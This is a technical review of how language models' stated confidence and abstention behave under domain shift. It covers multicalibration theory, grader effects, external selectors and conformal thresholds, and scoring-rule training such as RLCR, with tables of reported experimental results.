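Theorists distinguish two kinds of domain shift. In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the chance of a right answer to any given question stays the same. In concept shift, that chance changes. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy questions in its training data right and 50% of the hard ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Its accuracy in training is 70%.

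*The mix of questions changes, and the model's confidence distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.* The model assigns 0.9 confidence to its answers on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones. If users ask only hard questions, its confidence is always 0.5 and it is right half the time. Accuracy drops by 20 points, but the ECE is still 0. The Brier score rises from 0.17 to 0.25 only because hard questions are less predictable.

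*The mix changes, and the model states the same confidence for easy and hard questions.* Another model gives the same answers but states 0.7 on every question. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.20 when users ask only hard questions, although no individual question has become harder.

*A cue stops predicting accuracy.* Suppose that the easy questions are easy because they resemble well-known puzzles, and that the model states 0.9 because of this resemblance. In the new domain, half of the questions still resemble well-known puzzles, but many of these have an altered detail, and the model gets only 50% of that half right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.4 on that half and matches it on the rest, so the ECE is 0.20. The AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.50.

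| What happens | ECE in training | Brier in training | ECE in new domain | Brier in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only hard questions remain; confidence was 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only hard questions remain; confidence was always 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Resemblance to a known puzzle stops predicting success | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 50% in every row. The training results in the top and bottom rows are identical, so measuring confidence and accuracy on the training questions could not show which of these models will stay calibrated. But the pooling model has a worse Brier score in training, so a proper scoring rule rewards separating the two kinds of question.

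That incentive is weak when one kind is rare. If a share s of the training questions are hard, pooling adds s(1 − s) × 0.4² to the expected Brier score. This is 0.04 when half of the questions are hard, but only about 0.003 when 2% are. With 2% hard questions, the pooling model assigns a confidence of about 0.89 to every question. If its users then ask only hard questions, its ECE is 0.39, even though pooling barely raised its Brier score in training.

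The altered puzzles also show that the type of shift depends on which features one considers. Given the full text of a question, including the altered detail, the model's chance of answering correctly may not have changed. It has changed only when questions are grouped by the cue they share. A model that detected the alteration could have stated a lower confidence.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a reason to expect confident errors on such questions. Training only for correctness pushes the probability of one response towards 1, and they point out that a network's outputs change gradually as its input changes. A slightly different question therefore also gets a response with probability near 1, even though the right answer may be completely different. Their argument is about response probabilities. A stated confidence trained with a proper scoring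 rule need not be extreme, but it too may change little between a familiar puzzle and an altered copy.

### Calibration within groups

The pooling problem is well known in fairness research. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender who predicts whether people will repay a mortgage. In one disadvantaged community, few people can repay. If the lender gives every member the community's average probability of repaying, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community, but its qualified members can't get loans.

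Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. In a later and more general form, one chooses a class C of functions c that take values between −1 and 1, and requires that

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[c(x,f(x))\,(v-f(x))\bigr]\Bigr| \le \alpha\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

For a function that is 1 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, the pooling model gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.1, so it fails the test at any tolerance α below 0.1. Including functions of the confidence f(x) lets the test check each confidence level within each group.

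Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm looks for a group and a confidence level where the average outcome differs from the confidence, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more violations. This loses almost no accuracy, because each correction moves predictions towards the observed outcomes. But it needs labelled examples, and a program must be able to tell from the input whether an example belongs to a group. The groups must also be large enough. Their bound on the number of examples needed grows about 32-fold when the smallest group shrinks from 10% of the population to 1%. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the search cannot be fast for every collection of groups.

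The usual rewards for calibration average over all training questions, so they don't include any such search, but multicalibration could still arise as a by-product. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that for most network sizes, the network with the lowest squared loss is multicalibrated for all groups that a much smaller network can recognise. Otherwise, adding the smaller network as a correction would give a larger network with noticeably lower loss. This can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because the lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less and can't drop below 0. For groups that a network of 1,000 nodes can recognise, and a tolerance of 0.1, there are at most about 100,000 such sizes.

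That tolerance is loose for small groups, because the definition weights each group by its size. If a group makes up less than a tenth of the training questions, a model can give any confidence on those questions and still meet a tolerance of 0.1. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies the possible number of unlucky sizes by 100 and requires a loss within 0.0001 of the minimum. Błasiok and colleagues also caution that their theorem doesn't show whether ordinary training finds such a network or how many examples it would need. The theorem makes multicalibration plausible for common, easily recognised kinds of question but gives little assurance about rare ones.

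### Carrying calibration to a new population

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, show why calibration within groups helps when the population changes. Let w(x) be the ratio between how common question x is in the new domain and how common it is in training. If the chance of a right answer to each question stays the same, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[v-f(x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\bigl[w(x)\,(v-f(x))\bigr]$$

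The right-hand side has the same form as the multicalibration condition, with w in place of c. If the chosen class contains w, a model that is multicalibrated in training has an average confidence in the new domain that nearly matches its accuracy there, even without training on data from that domain. For the pooling model, w is 2 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, so the formula gives 0.5 × 2 × (0.5 − 0.7) = −0.2, which is the overconfidence in the example.

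Kim and colleagues tested the idea with two American health surveys. Within 15 years, 27.7% of adults in the first survey had died, compared with 17.6% in the second, largely because the surveys sampled different groups of people. An ordinary prediction model trained on the first survey missed the second survey's death rate by 1.1 percentage points. A multicalibration step that used only the first survey reduced that error to 0.5 points, and reduced the error among people aged 18 to 24 from 6.0 points to 1.8.

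The theorem has three requirements that a developer of language models can't easily check. First, the outcome must depend on the question in the same way in both domains, so the theorem doesn't cover the altered puzzles. Second, the chosen class must contain w or something close to it. In a second experiment, on voting, Kim and colleagues found considerable errors when they multicalibrated with decision trees under a population shift that trees describe poorly. As *HappyMap* (2023) notes, nobody can estimate w without samples from the new domain, so the developer has to guess in advance which shifts will occur. Third, the training set must contain the kinds of question that users will ask. If a kind never appears in training, w is infinite there and the formula gives no guarantee.

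Kim and colleagues' main theorem also concerns only averages. If a model's confidence is 0.9 on half of the new questions and 0.1 on the other half, and it gets 50% right in each half, its average confidence is correct but its ECE is 0.4. To rule this out, the class must also contain w restricted to each confidence level. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a stronger theorem of this kind, in which multicalibration itself transfers, but that theorem also assumes covariate shift.

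For concept shift, *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) defines groups by questions and outcomes together. The class must contain every ratio between the new and old distributions of question–outcome pairs. For the altered puzzles, it must allow for the possibility that resemblance to a known puzzle stops predicting a right answer. The paper proves that this form of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, meaning the same prediction rule is best in every domain. A developer can look for such a rule by training on several domains where the cues mean different things.

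### Calibration across several training domains

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a program that estimates a 90% chance of illness for some patients. In one hospital 85% of these patients are ill, and in another 95%. If each hospital contributes the same number of them, 90% are ill overall and the program looks calibrated. The difference suggests that the program relies on something whose link to illness varies between hospitals, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays.

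If a model is calibrated in each domain separately, it is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Its predictions at confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time in every domain, so they are right 90% of the time in the mixture. Wald and colleagues go beyond mixtures in a simplified setting with linear classifiers and normally distributed features. Some features have the same relation to the outcome in every domain, while others, called spurious, have a relation that varies. They prove that if a classifier is calibrated in more than twice as many domains as there are spurious features, and the domains vary enough, it must ignore all the spurious features. It is then calibrated in every other domain of the same type.

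If answers with a particular cue are 90% accurate in one domain and 50% accurate in another, no single confidence level for that cue can be right in both. A model that is calibrated in both domains must therefore base its confidence on something else. With many cues, errors from one can offset errors from another in a few domains, and it takes more domains to rule this out.

Wald and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a penalty for miscalibration in each domain. Accuracy in detecting tumours at a hospital absent from the training data rose from 67% to 76%, and accuracy in classifying land use in the worst unseen region rose from 33% to 44%. These gains in accuracy don't directly show that calibration carried over. Wald and colleagues describe their theory as motivation for the method rather than a full justification, because it covers only linear models with unlimited data.

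Language-model training rarely resembles this setting. The calibration rewards in use pool all the questions, so overconfidence on one source can cancel underconfidence on another wherever the model doesn't tell the two apart. Many experiments also train on only one or two kinds of task, often mathematics. Nobody knows how many unstable cues a large model's confidence depends on. If there were 100, the theorem would require more than 200 domains. That number doesn't apply literally to a nonlinear network, but it shows that calibration in two or three domains is weak evidence of calibration in others.

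### The grader is part of the training data

The outcome v in all these formulas is the grader's decision. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, for example, train the model's confidence to predict the result of an automatic check against a reference answer. The earlier example of a lenient grader is one case of a general formula. If the grader accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, and the model's answer has a chance p of being right, the confidence that maximises the reward is

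$$q = a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the grader rejects a tenth of right answers and all wrong ones, so that a = 0.9 and b = 0. A model that is always right then learns to state 0.9, and a model that is right half the time learns to state 0.45. A test with the same grader will give an ECE of 0 in both cases. If people who recognise every right answer then grade the same answers to the same questions, both models will turn out to be underconfident.

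A grader that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers of every kind does little harm, because dividing the model's stated confidence by 0.9 corrects for the error. But graders make more mistakes on some kinds of answer, such as those with several valid phrasings, and a model can learn to state low confidence in such answers whether or not they are true. A developer who changes the grader therefore causes a concept shift that is easy to overlook.

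### Early evidence from classifiers and question answering

Before the current generation of language models, researchers had found that calibration often deteriorated outside the training domain. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested classifiers of images, newsgroup posts and online advertisements. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also tested temperature scaling, which recalibrates a model by adjusting all its probabilities with one number fitted on held-out examples. Another method they tested was ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks.

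Better calibration on the original data usually didn't carry over to altered data. On the worst quarter of the distorted versions of a standard set of small images, ECE was at least 0.29 for an ordinary network, 0.18 after temperature scaling and 0.11 for an ensemble of ten networks. Temperature scaling fitted on the original images still helped, but much less than it did without distortion. On the advertising data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input values at random, it raised the median ECE from 0.10 to 0.11. Ensembles did best in most of the tests, but their calibration also worsened as the distortion grew.

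In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang found a similar problem in a model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested it on an equal mix of those and questions from another dataset. Of the answers the model gave a probability of 0.6, about 80% were right in the original domain and 45% in the others. A threshold on this probability let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

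Kamath and colleagues then trained a separate classifier to predict the model's errors from the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. When they required 80% accuracy among the accepted answers, the model could answer 48% of the questions using its own probability, and 54% using a classifier trained on the original domain alone. This rose to 56% when half of the classifier's training examples came from another dataset that was not in the test. A perfect classifier would have reached 75%. Removing passage length cut the 56% to 52%, probably because passage length helps to tell the datasets apart, which the pooling model failed to do. The gains were largest when the extra training data resembled the test data.

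Some of the apparent miscalibration came from grading. The model was underconfident in the original domain because training had supplied one reference answer per question, while the test accepted several. When Kamath and colleagues removed the additional answers from the test, the model was well calibrated in that domain but still overconfident elsewhere. They also examined 100 of the classifier's most confident "errors" for each of two pairs of datasets, and found that 62% in one pair and 34% in the other were valid alternative answers or slightly different selections of words.

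These experiments show that good calibration in one domain doesn't guarantee it in another, even when the training loss is a proper scoring rule. They are weaker evidence about current language models, because the older systems had seen far less varied data and produced their probabilities in one step, without working through a problem or checking the result.

### Whether judging one's own uncertainty is a general skill

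Defenders of trained calibration can reply that a reasoning model may base its confidence on signs that mean the same thing in every domain. Two attempts at a problem may give different answers, a step in an argument may lack support, or the model may be unable to recall a fact that its answer needs. Such signs could predict errors in law as well as in mathematics. Wald and colleagues would call them stable features, and if the model already relied on them, training on a few domains might be enough to calibrate it in others. Finlay and colleagues report that their method was the best calibrated of those they compared on science and trivia questions outside its training domain.

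This reply and the domain-bound view predict different results. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 70% in training, 40% in a harder domain and 90% in an easier one. If it has only learned how often it succeeds on questions like those in training, its average confidence should stay near 70% in both new domains. If it has learned to judge its own work, its average confidence should move towards 40% in the harder domain and 90% in the easier one, and within each domain it should still give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A fall in average confidence alone would not show that the model judges its own work, since it could simply be lowering its confidence on anything unfamiliar.

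When the model states its confidence should also matter. Finlay and colleagues ask for one estimate before the model reasons and another after it has answered. The first can depend only on the question, while the second can also draw on the attempt itself. If calibration comes from a general ability to check its work, the second estimate's calibration should carry over better to new domains. On the altered puzzles, the model might start at 0.9 confidence because the question looks familiar, but it should lower that estimate when the familiar answer doesn't fit the altered detail.

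## The view that confidence should be set outside the answering model

A model trained to state its confidence uses the same weights to answer questions and to judge its answers. Some researchers would separate these tasks, leaving the model only to answer while another component estimates the chance that each answer is right and decides whether to release it. Developers can refit this component without retraining the model when the model, the questions or the consequences of an error change. An early example was Kamath and colleagues' classifier, which predicted a question-answering model's errors from features such as passage length.

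### From a candidate answer to a decision

Systems of this kind work in four steps:

1. The model gives its best answer to the question, even if it is unsure.
2. A scorer rates the answer. The score may be P(True), a token probability, agreement between samples, or the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal activations.
3. A recalibration formula, fitted on labelled examples, turns the score into a probability of being right.
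4. The system releases the answer if this probability exceeds the user's threshold t, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

Terven and colleagues, for example, start from z, the difference in raw scores behind P(True), and fit two numbers, α and β:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha z+\beta)}}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is ordinary P(True). Suppose the model is overconfident on the labelled examples, and the best fit is α = 0.5 and β = −0.8. The confidence for an answer with z = 3 then drops from 0.95 to 0.67, so the system would release the answer if the threshold were 0.65 but withhold it if the threshold were 0.85. Such a correction doesn't change the order of the answers, so improving the ranking requires a better scorer.

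An external confidence threshold gives developers direct control over abstention. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of answers released, which isn't guaranteed when the model itself decides whether to abstain. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), the system used a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain and only recorded the model's own abstention flag. The designers could therefore audit the decision and measure how errors changed with coverage.

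### A learned selector against reinforcement learning

Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model. They trained and calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on 2,000 other TriviaQA questions. They also tested, without refitting anything, on 500 questions from NQ-Open, which consists of queries people typed into Google.

For the external approach, they collected four answers from the original model to each of 2,000 training questions. They then trained a copy of the model, called the selector, to predict which of these 8,000 answers were right, and recalibrated it on 500 further questions. The baseline filter was the original model's P(True), recalibrated on the same 500 questions.

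For the internal approach, they trained the model to answer or abstain, using the evaluation score (1 − t, −t or 0) as the reward. Each update compared a response's reward with the average of the other responses in its group. Four variants differed in group size, in whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and in whether the penalty followed the threshold in the prompt or stayed at 0.75. Training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the main tests used 0.65 and 0.85. They trained each system three times with different random seeds.

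| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA selective risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open selective risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| RL, groups of four, one threshold | 27.5% | 28.7% | −0.009 | 12.8% | 55.6% | −0.038 |
| RL, groups of eight, one threshold | 31.0% | 25.7% | −0.001 | 12.5% | 54.1% | −0.036 |
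| RL, groups of eight, three thresholds | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| RL, groups of eight, three thresholds, fixed penalty | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.027 | 23.4% | 58.5% | −0.077 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, averaged over the two thresholds, the selector released more answers than the filter and made fewer errors. It scored higher with all three seeds. At a threshold of 0.65, each system released about 40% of the answers, and the error rate was 16.2% for the selector and 23.0% for the filter. Nearly all of the gain in coverage came at 0.85, where the filter released two answers out of 2,000 and the selector released 21%, with an error rate of 11.3%.

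The selector's extra training labels don't explain its advantage. When Terven and colleagues refit the old P(True) score on the same 8,000 labels, the result was almost identical to the filter's. The selector had learned to rank answers better, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain, since coverage fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%. But none of the four variants matched the calibrated filter's average score, and none of the three refinements gave a consistent gain. For example, making the penalty follow the stated threshold raised the score with two seeds and lowered it with the third.

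The way the reward is calculated may explain the variation between seeds, though Terven and colleagues don't claim this. At t = 0.75 a right answer earns 0.25 and a wrong one −0.75, while at t = 0.90 they earn 0.10 and −0.90, so the difference is 1 at both thresholds. If every response in a group is an answer, subtracting the group's average from each reward cancels out the threshold. The model can therefore learn from the penalty only when some of its sampled responses are abstentions.

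The comparison was also unequal, because each reinforcement-learning run was limited to 504 questions to save time, about a quarter of the number used for the selector. The result supports the selector as the better choice on a small budget, but it doesn't show what longer reinforcement learning would achieve.

On NQ-Open the selector scored below a system that never answers. Breaking even required an error rate among released answers of at most 35% at a threshold of 0.65 and 15% at 0.85, but its actual rates were 46% and 34%. Its ranking of answers transferred much better than its probabilities, which were too high for the new questions. The AUROC was 0.79, so much of what it had learned about spotting errors still applied. Terven and colleagues did not test whether recalibrating on NQ-Open labels would raise the score above zero.

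Strict grading made the results look somewhat worse than they were. The grader accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers, and a human review of 150 responses found 40 correct answers that it had marked wrong. Correcting these left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and raised its NQ-Open score to −0.004, still below zero.

### Whether abstention training improves the abstaining

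A model trained to abstain may make fewer errors because it withholds the right answers to withhold, or because training also improved its answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated these effects. They compared systems at the same coverage c, by setting the external threshold so that it released as many answers as the trained model gave. Selective risk is then

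$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers every question. G_dis is the share of abstentions that replaced a wrong answer. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong, which leaves 10 errors among the other 60, an error rate of 16.7%. If training also produces a net gain of three correct answers among those 60, 7 errors remain and the error rate falls to 11.7%, even though the choice of which answers to withhold has not improved.

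Zhang and colleagues compared external filters with TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The figure was 59.5% for a filter using token probabilities and 84.6% for one using semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

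The paper's own method, TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select), therefore trains the model only to answer correctly and leaves abstention to an external score. When a classifier on the model's activations provided that score, TAPS's selective risk averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. On the two instruction-tuned models, TAPS was 0.3 points worse on average. TAPS beat two other abstention-training methods by 8 and 9 points, but many of the simpler methods also beat them, including a filter on the original model with no accuracy training.

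The larger difference was in control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, and in eight of nine settings its coverage varied by less than 5 points. A TAPS user can choose any coverage by moving the threshold. Adding a threshold to a model trained to abstain works less well, because the threshold can only withhold more answers, not recover those the model declined to give.

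These results concern ranking, not calibration, so a developer who wants a particular error rate would still have to recalibrate the score.

### A companion trained alongside the model

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) use the answers a model produces during reinforcement learning to train a separate confidence estimator. Their system, CoCal, saves the model's activations for each response together with the grader's verdict. A small four-layer network then learns to predict the verdict by minimising the Brier score. The answering model keeps its ordinary correctness reward, and training the estimator does not change the answering model's weights.

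The argument for separation is that answering questions and estimating confidence suit different methods. A model has to explore many lines of reasoning to improve its answers, and reinforcement learning is designed for that. Estimating the chance that a response is right is an ordinary prediction problem, with the grader's mark as the known target.

Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On five mathematics tests, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.105 and 0.86 for RLCR, whose reward combines correctness with a Brier penalty. The model's accuracy was 63.8% with CoCal and 53.9% with RLCR. RLCR's lower accuracy may be specific to this setting, since accuracy fell by only about one point when Damani and colleagues added the Brier penalty on questions that combine several passages.

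Ni and colleagues tested the companion across domains by moving it from mathematics to five sets of factual questions without refitting it. They had trained one version on right-or-wrong verdicts and another on scores that gave a right response less credit if the model's other attempts at the problem usually failed. The second version's ECE stayed at 0.10, while RLCR's rose to 0.35. RLCR's average confidence was 0.60 on mathematics, where 54% of answers were right, and 0.62 on the factual questions, where 31% were.

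CoCal's discrimination worsened more than its calibration. The AUROC of the version trained on plain verdicts fell from 0.90 to 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 obtained from agreement between repeated samples. The low average ECE also hides uneven results. On WebQuestions, one of the five sets, the second version gave an average confidence of 0.44 to answers that were right 57% of the time.

A companion trained only on the finished model's responses did worse on the factual questions, with an ECE of 0.18 under the same scoring scheme. Ni and colleagues suggest that early training helps because a weaker model makes more varied mistakes, which become rarer as it improves.

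The tests also included moving companions between models, all descended from the same starting weights. When companions were moved between stages of one training run, ECE stayed between 0.09 and 0.12. On models trained with DCPO, a rival confidence method, CoCal improved on the model's own stated confidence at all three stages tested. On models trained with RLCR, it did so at the earliest stage but less reliably afterwards, perhaps because RLCR adds written reasoning about confidence and so changes the activations more. A model from another family would need its own companion.

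### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that works on a few hundred labelled examples may do so by luck. Conformal methods use such examples to choose a threshold or a set of candidate answers with a stated statistical guarantee. In their classic form, they return a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. Researchers have adapted them to systems that give one answer or abstain.

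Dong and Shinnou (2026) describe a simple version in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. They count the calibration answers each candidate threshold would release and the errors among them, then use these counts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that releases the most answers while its bound stays within the user's limit. If no threshold qualifies, the procedure reports that the limit is unattainable.

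The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold keeps selective risk within the limit. Because trying many thresholds gives luck more chances, each of K thresholds must pass a stricter test, with a failure probability of γ = δ/K. Even a perfect record needs a minimum size to pass. If n released answers contain no errors, the bound is

$$1-\gamma^{1/n}$$

Validating a single threshold with a 10% error limit and a 5% failure probability requires at least 29 released answers with no errors. With 100 candidate thresholds, the minimum rises to 73.

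Some conformal methods guarantee less than this. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a limit on the error rate among released answers from a limit on the chance that the system both answers and is wrong. A system that answers 10% of questions and gets half of those answers wrong meets a 5% limit of the second kind, even though its error rate among released answers is 50%.

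All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that swapping calibration examples with future ones does not change their joint distribution. This holds if both come independently from the same distribution and the model and its settings stay fixed. The method doesn't need an accurate model or a well-calibrated score, because a poor score only leads to more abstention.

### When the threshold moves

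Changing the settings alone can break the assumption. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained model the same and varied the sampling temperature, which makes the output probabilities more or less extreme, and the numerical precision of the weights. In one test, they ran eight small models at low temperature and 4-bit precision, aiming for answer sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when calibrated under the same settings, but only 63.9% on average when calibrated under the other eleven combinations. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead.

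In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models with four to eight billion parameters stayed within a 10% limit on selective risk when the mix of questions changed. They calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then made half of the test questions hard. Selective risk exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mix stayed the same. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level eliminated these violations.

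Much of that protection came from answering fewer questions. Salem and colleagues' full method arranges groups in a hierarchy and sets a threshold for each, which cut Qwen3-4B's coverage on the unshifted questions from 85% to 48%. When they tuned a single threshold to release the same number of answers, it protected the worst-affected group about as well as the full method in five of six comparisons. The full method's practical advantage is that it finds a safe level of coverage automatically.

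Thresholds calibrated on one dataset and applied to another mostly failed by withholding too many answers. Salem and colleagues calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, and tested on ARC Challenge, which contains school science questions. With the MMLU-Pro threshold, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29% of the ARC questions and the other two models answered none. With a threshold calibrated on ARC itself, Llama answered 70%. Twenty-five labelled ARC questions were too few to certify a new threshold. Llama answered 28% of the questions with 50 labels, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

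They also applied thresholds set on NQ-Open to TriviaQA, and none of the models answered any questions. They attribute this to differences between the datasets. But the models also answered nothing after calibration on up to 500 TriviaQA labels, so either the score or the models' accuracy must have been too poor to meet a 10% limit in any case.

Excess errors appeared when the new conditions were harder than the old ones. For Qwen3-4B, a threshold calibrated on easy questions gave a 23% error rate among accepted answers to hard questions, with difficulty defined by another model's scores. Switching the same model to a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning raised selective risk from 7% to 20%. Recalibrating with the new prompt brought it back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

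### Labels, cost and the quality of the answers

An external component is itself a trained predictor, so the objections to trained calibration apply to it too. The NQ-Open result illustrates the problem. So does a test in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), in which an external threshold moved from TriviaQA to another dataset scored below a prompt that simply allowed the reply "I abstain". The advantage of an external component is that developers can repair it easily if they notice that the data have changed and can get labels.

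Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrate confidence without correctness labels in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They sample two responses to each question and record whether the answers agree. One comparison provides little information about a single question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model repeats its answer. They fit the confidence to that rate. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this cut the ECE of token probabilities from 0.20 to 0.07, close to the 0.05 that a related method achieved with correctness labels.

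A developer could therefore recalibrate on unlabelled questions from a new domain. Without this step, the correction can make calibration worse. When Zollo and colleagues moved it between two mathematics datasets, ECE was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for the uncorrected probabilities. A developer also can't use agreement to detect an error that the model makes every time. The developer could also adjust the threshold during use, as in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), but this requires feedback about the system's decisions.

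The amount of extra computation depends on the scorer. Ni and colleagues' companion adds 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 0.37 seconds to generate, while measuring agreement between ten samples takes 3.2 seconds. Terven and colleagues' selector requires another pass through a 14-billion-parameter model. The scorers that need the least computation use the model's activations, which users of a commercial model usually can't access. Zollo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the question and response to a small open model and using that model's activations instead, with almost no loss of performance.

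A filter can't correct a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, two of Salem and colleagues' models were wrong on more than 56% of the questions, and no useful threshold met the 10% limit, so the system abstained on everything. TAPS addresses this by training for accuracy separately, which lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the same filter on the untrained model. But accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier on activations held up better because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training. This means that each update to the answering model requires another round of labelling.

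An external score also doesn't change the confidence that the model itself states, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge of their companion. The model may therefore state near-certainty in an answer that the companion gives a 70% chance of being right, and users will see only the model's estimate unless the developer removes it or shows the companion's number beside it.

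## What scoring-rule training achieves and where it stops short

If the answering model learned to state its confidence honestly, users would not need a companion model's estimate to correct it. RLCR's reward is one point for a right answer minus a Brier penalty on the stated confidence, and the proofs show that a model maximises its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. Only experiments can show how close a real training run gets to this behaviour, and whether the model stays close to it when the questions change.

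### Learning from questions with missing evidence

Damani and colleagues built a training set in which a careful reader could often tell that the text supplied was not enough to answer the question. They started from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and supplied eight paragraphs with each of 20,000 training questions. These included both of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that had only been pretrained, and sampled 32 responses to each question. A response earned the point for correctness only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

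They compared RLCR with several ways of adding confidence to a model trained with a correctness-only reward. Two of these trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict from the question and response whether the answer was right, one by minimising log loss and the other by minimising the Brier score. Another used a linear probe, which needs less compute, to predict correctness from the answering model's internal activations. They tested the methods mainly on ordinary HotpotQA questions with both necessary paragraphs present, and then on six other datasets.

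| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, with log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
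| Same, with Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Same, with linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Same, with answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

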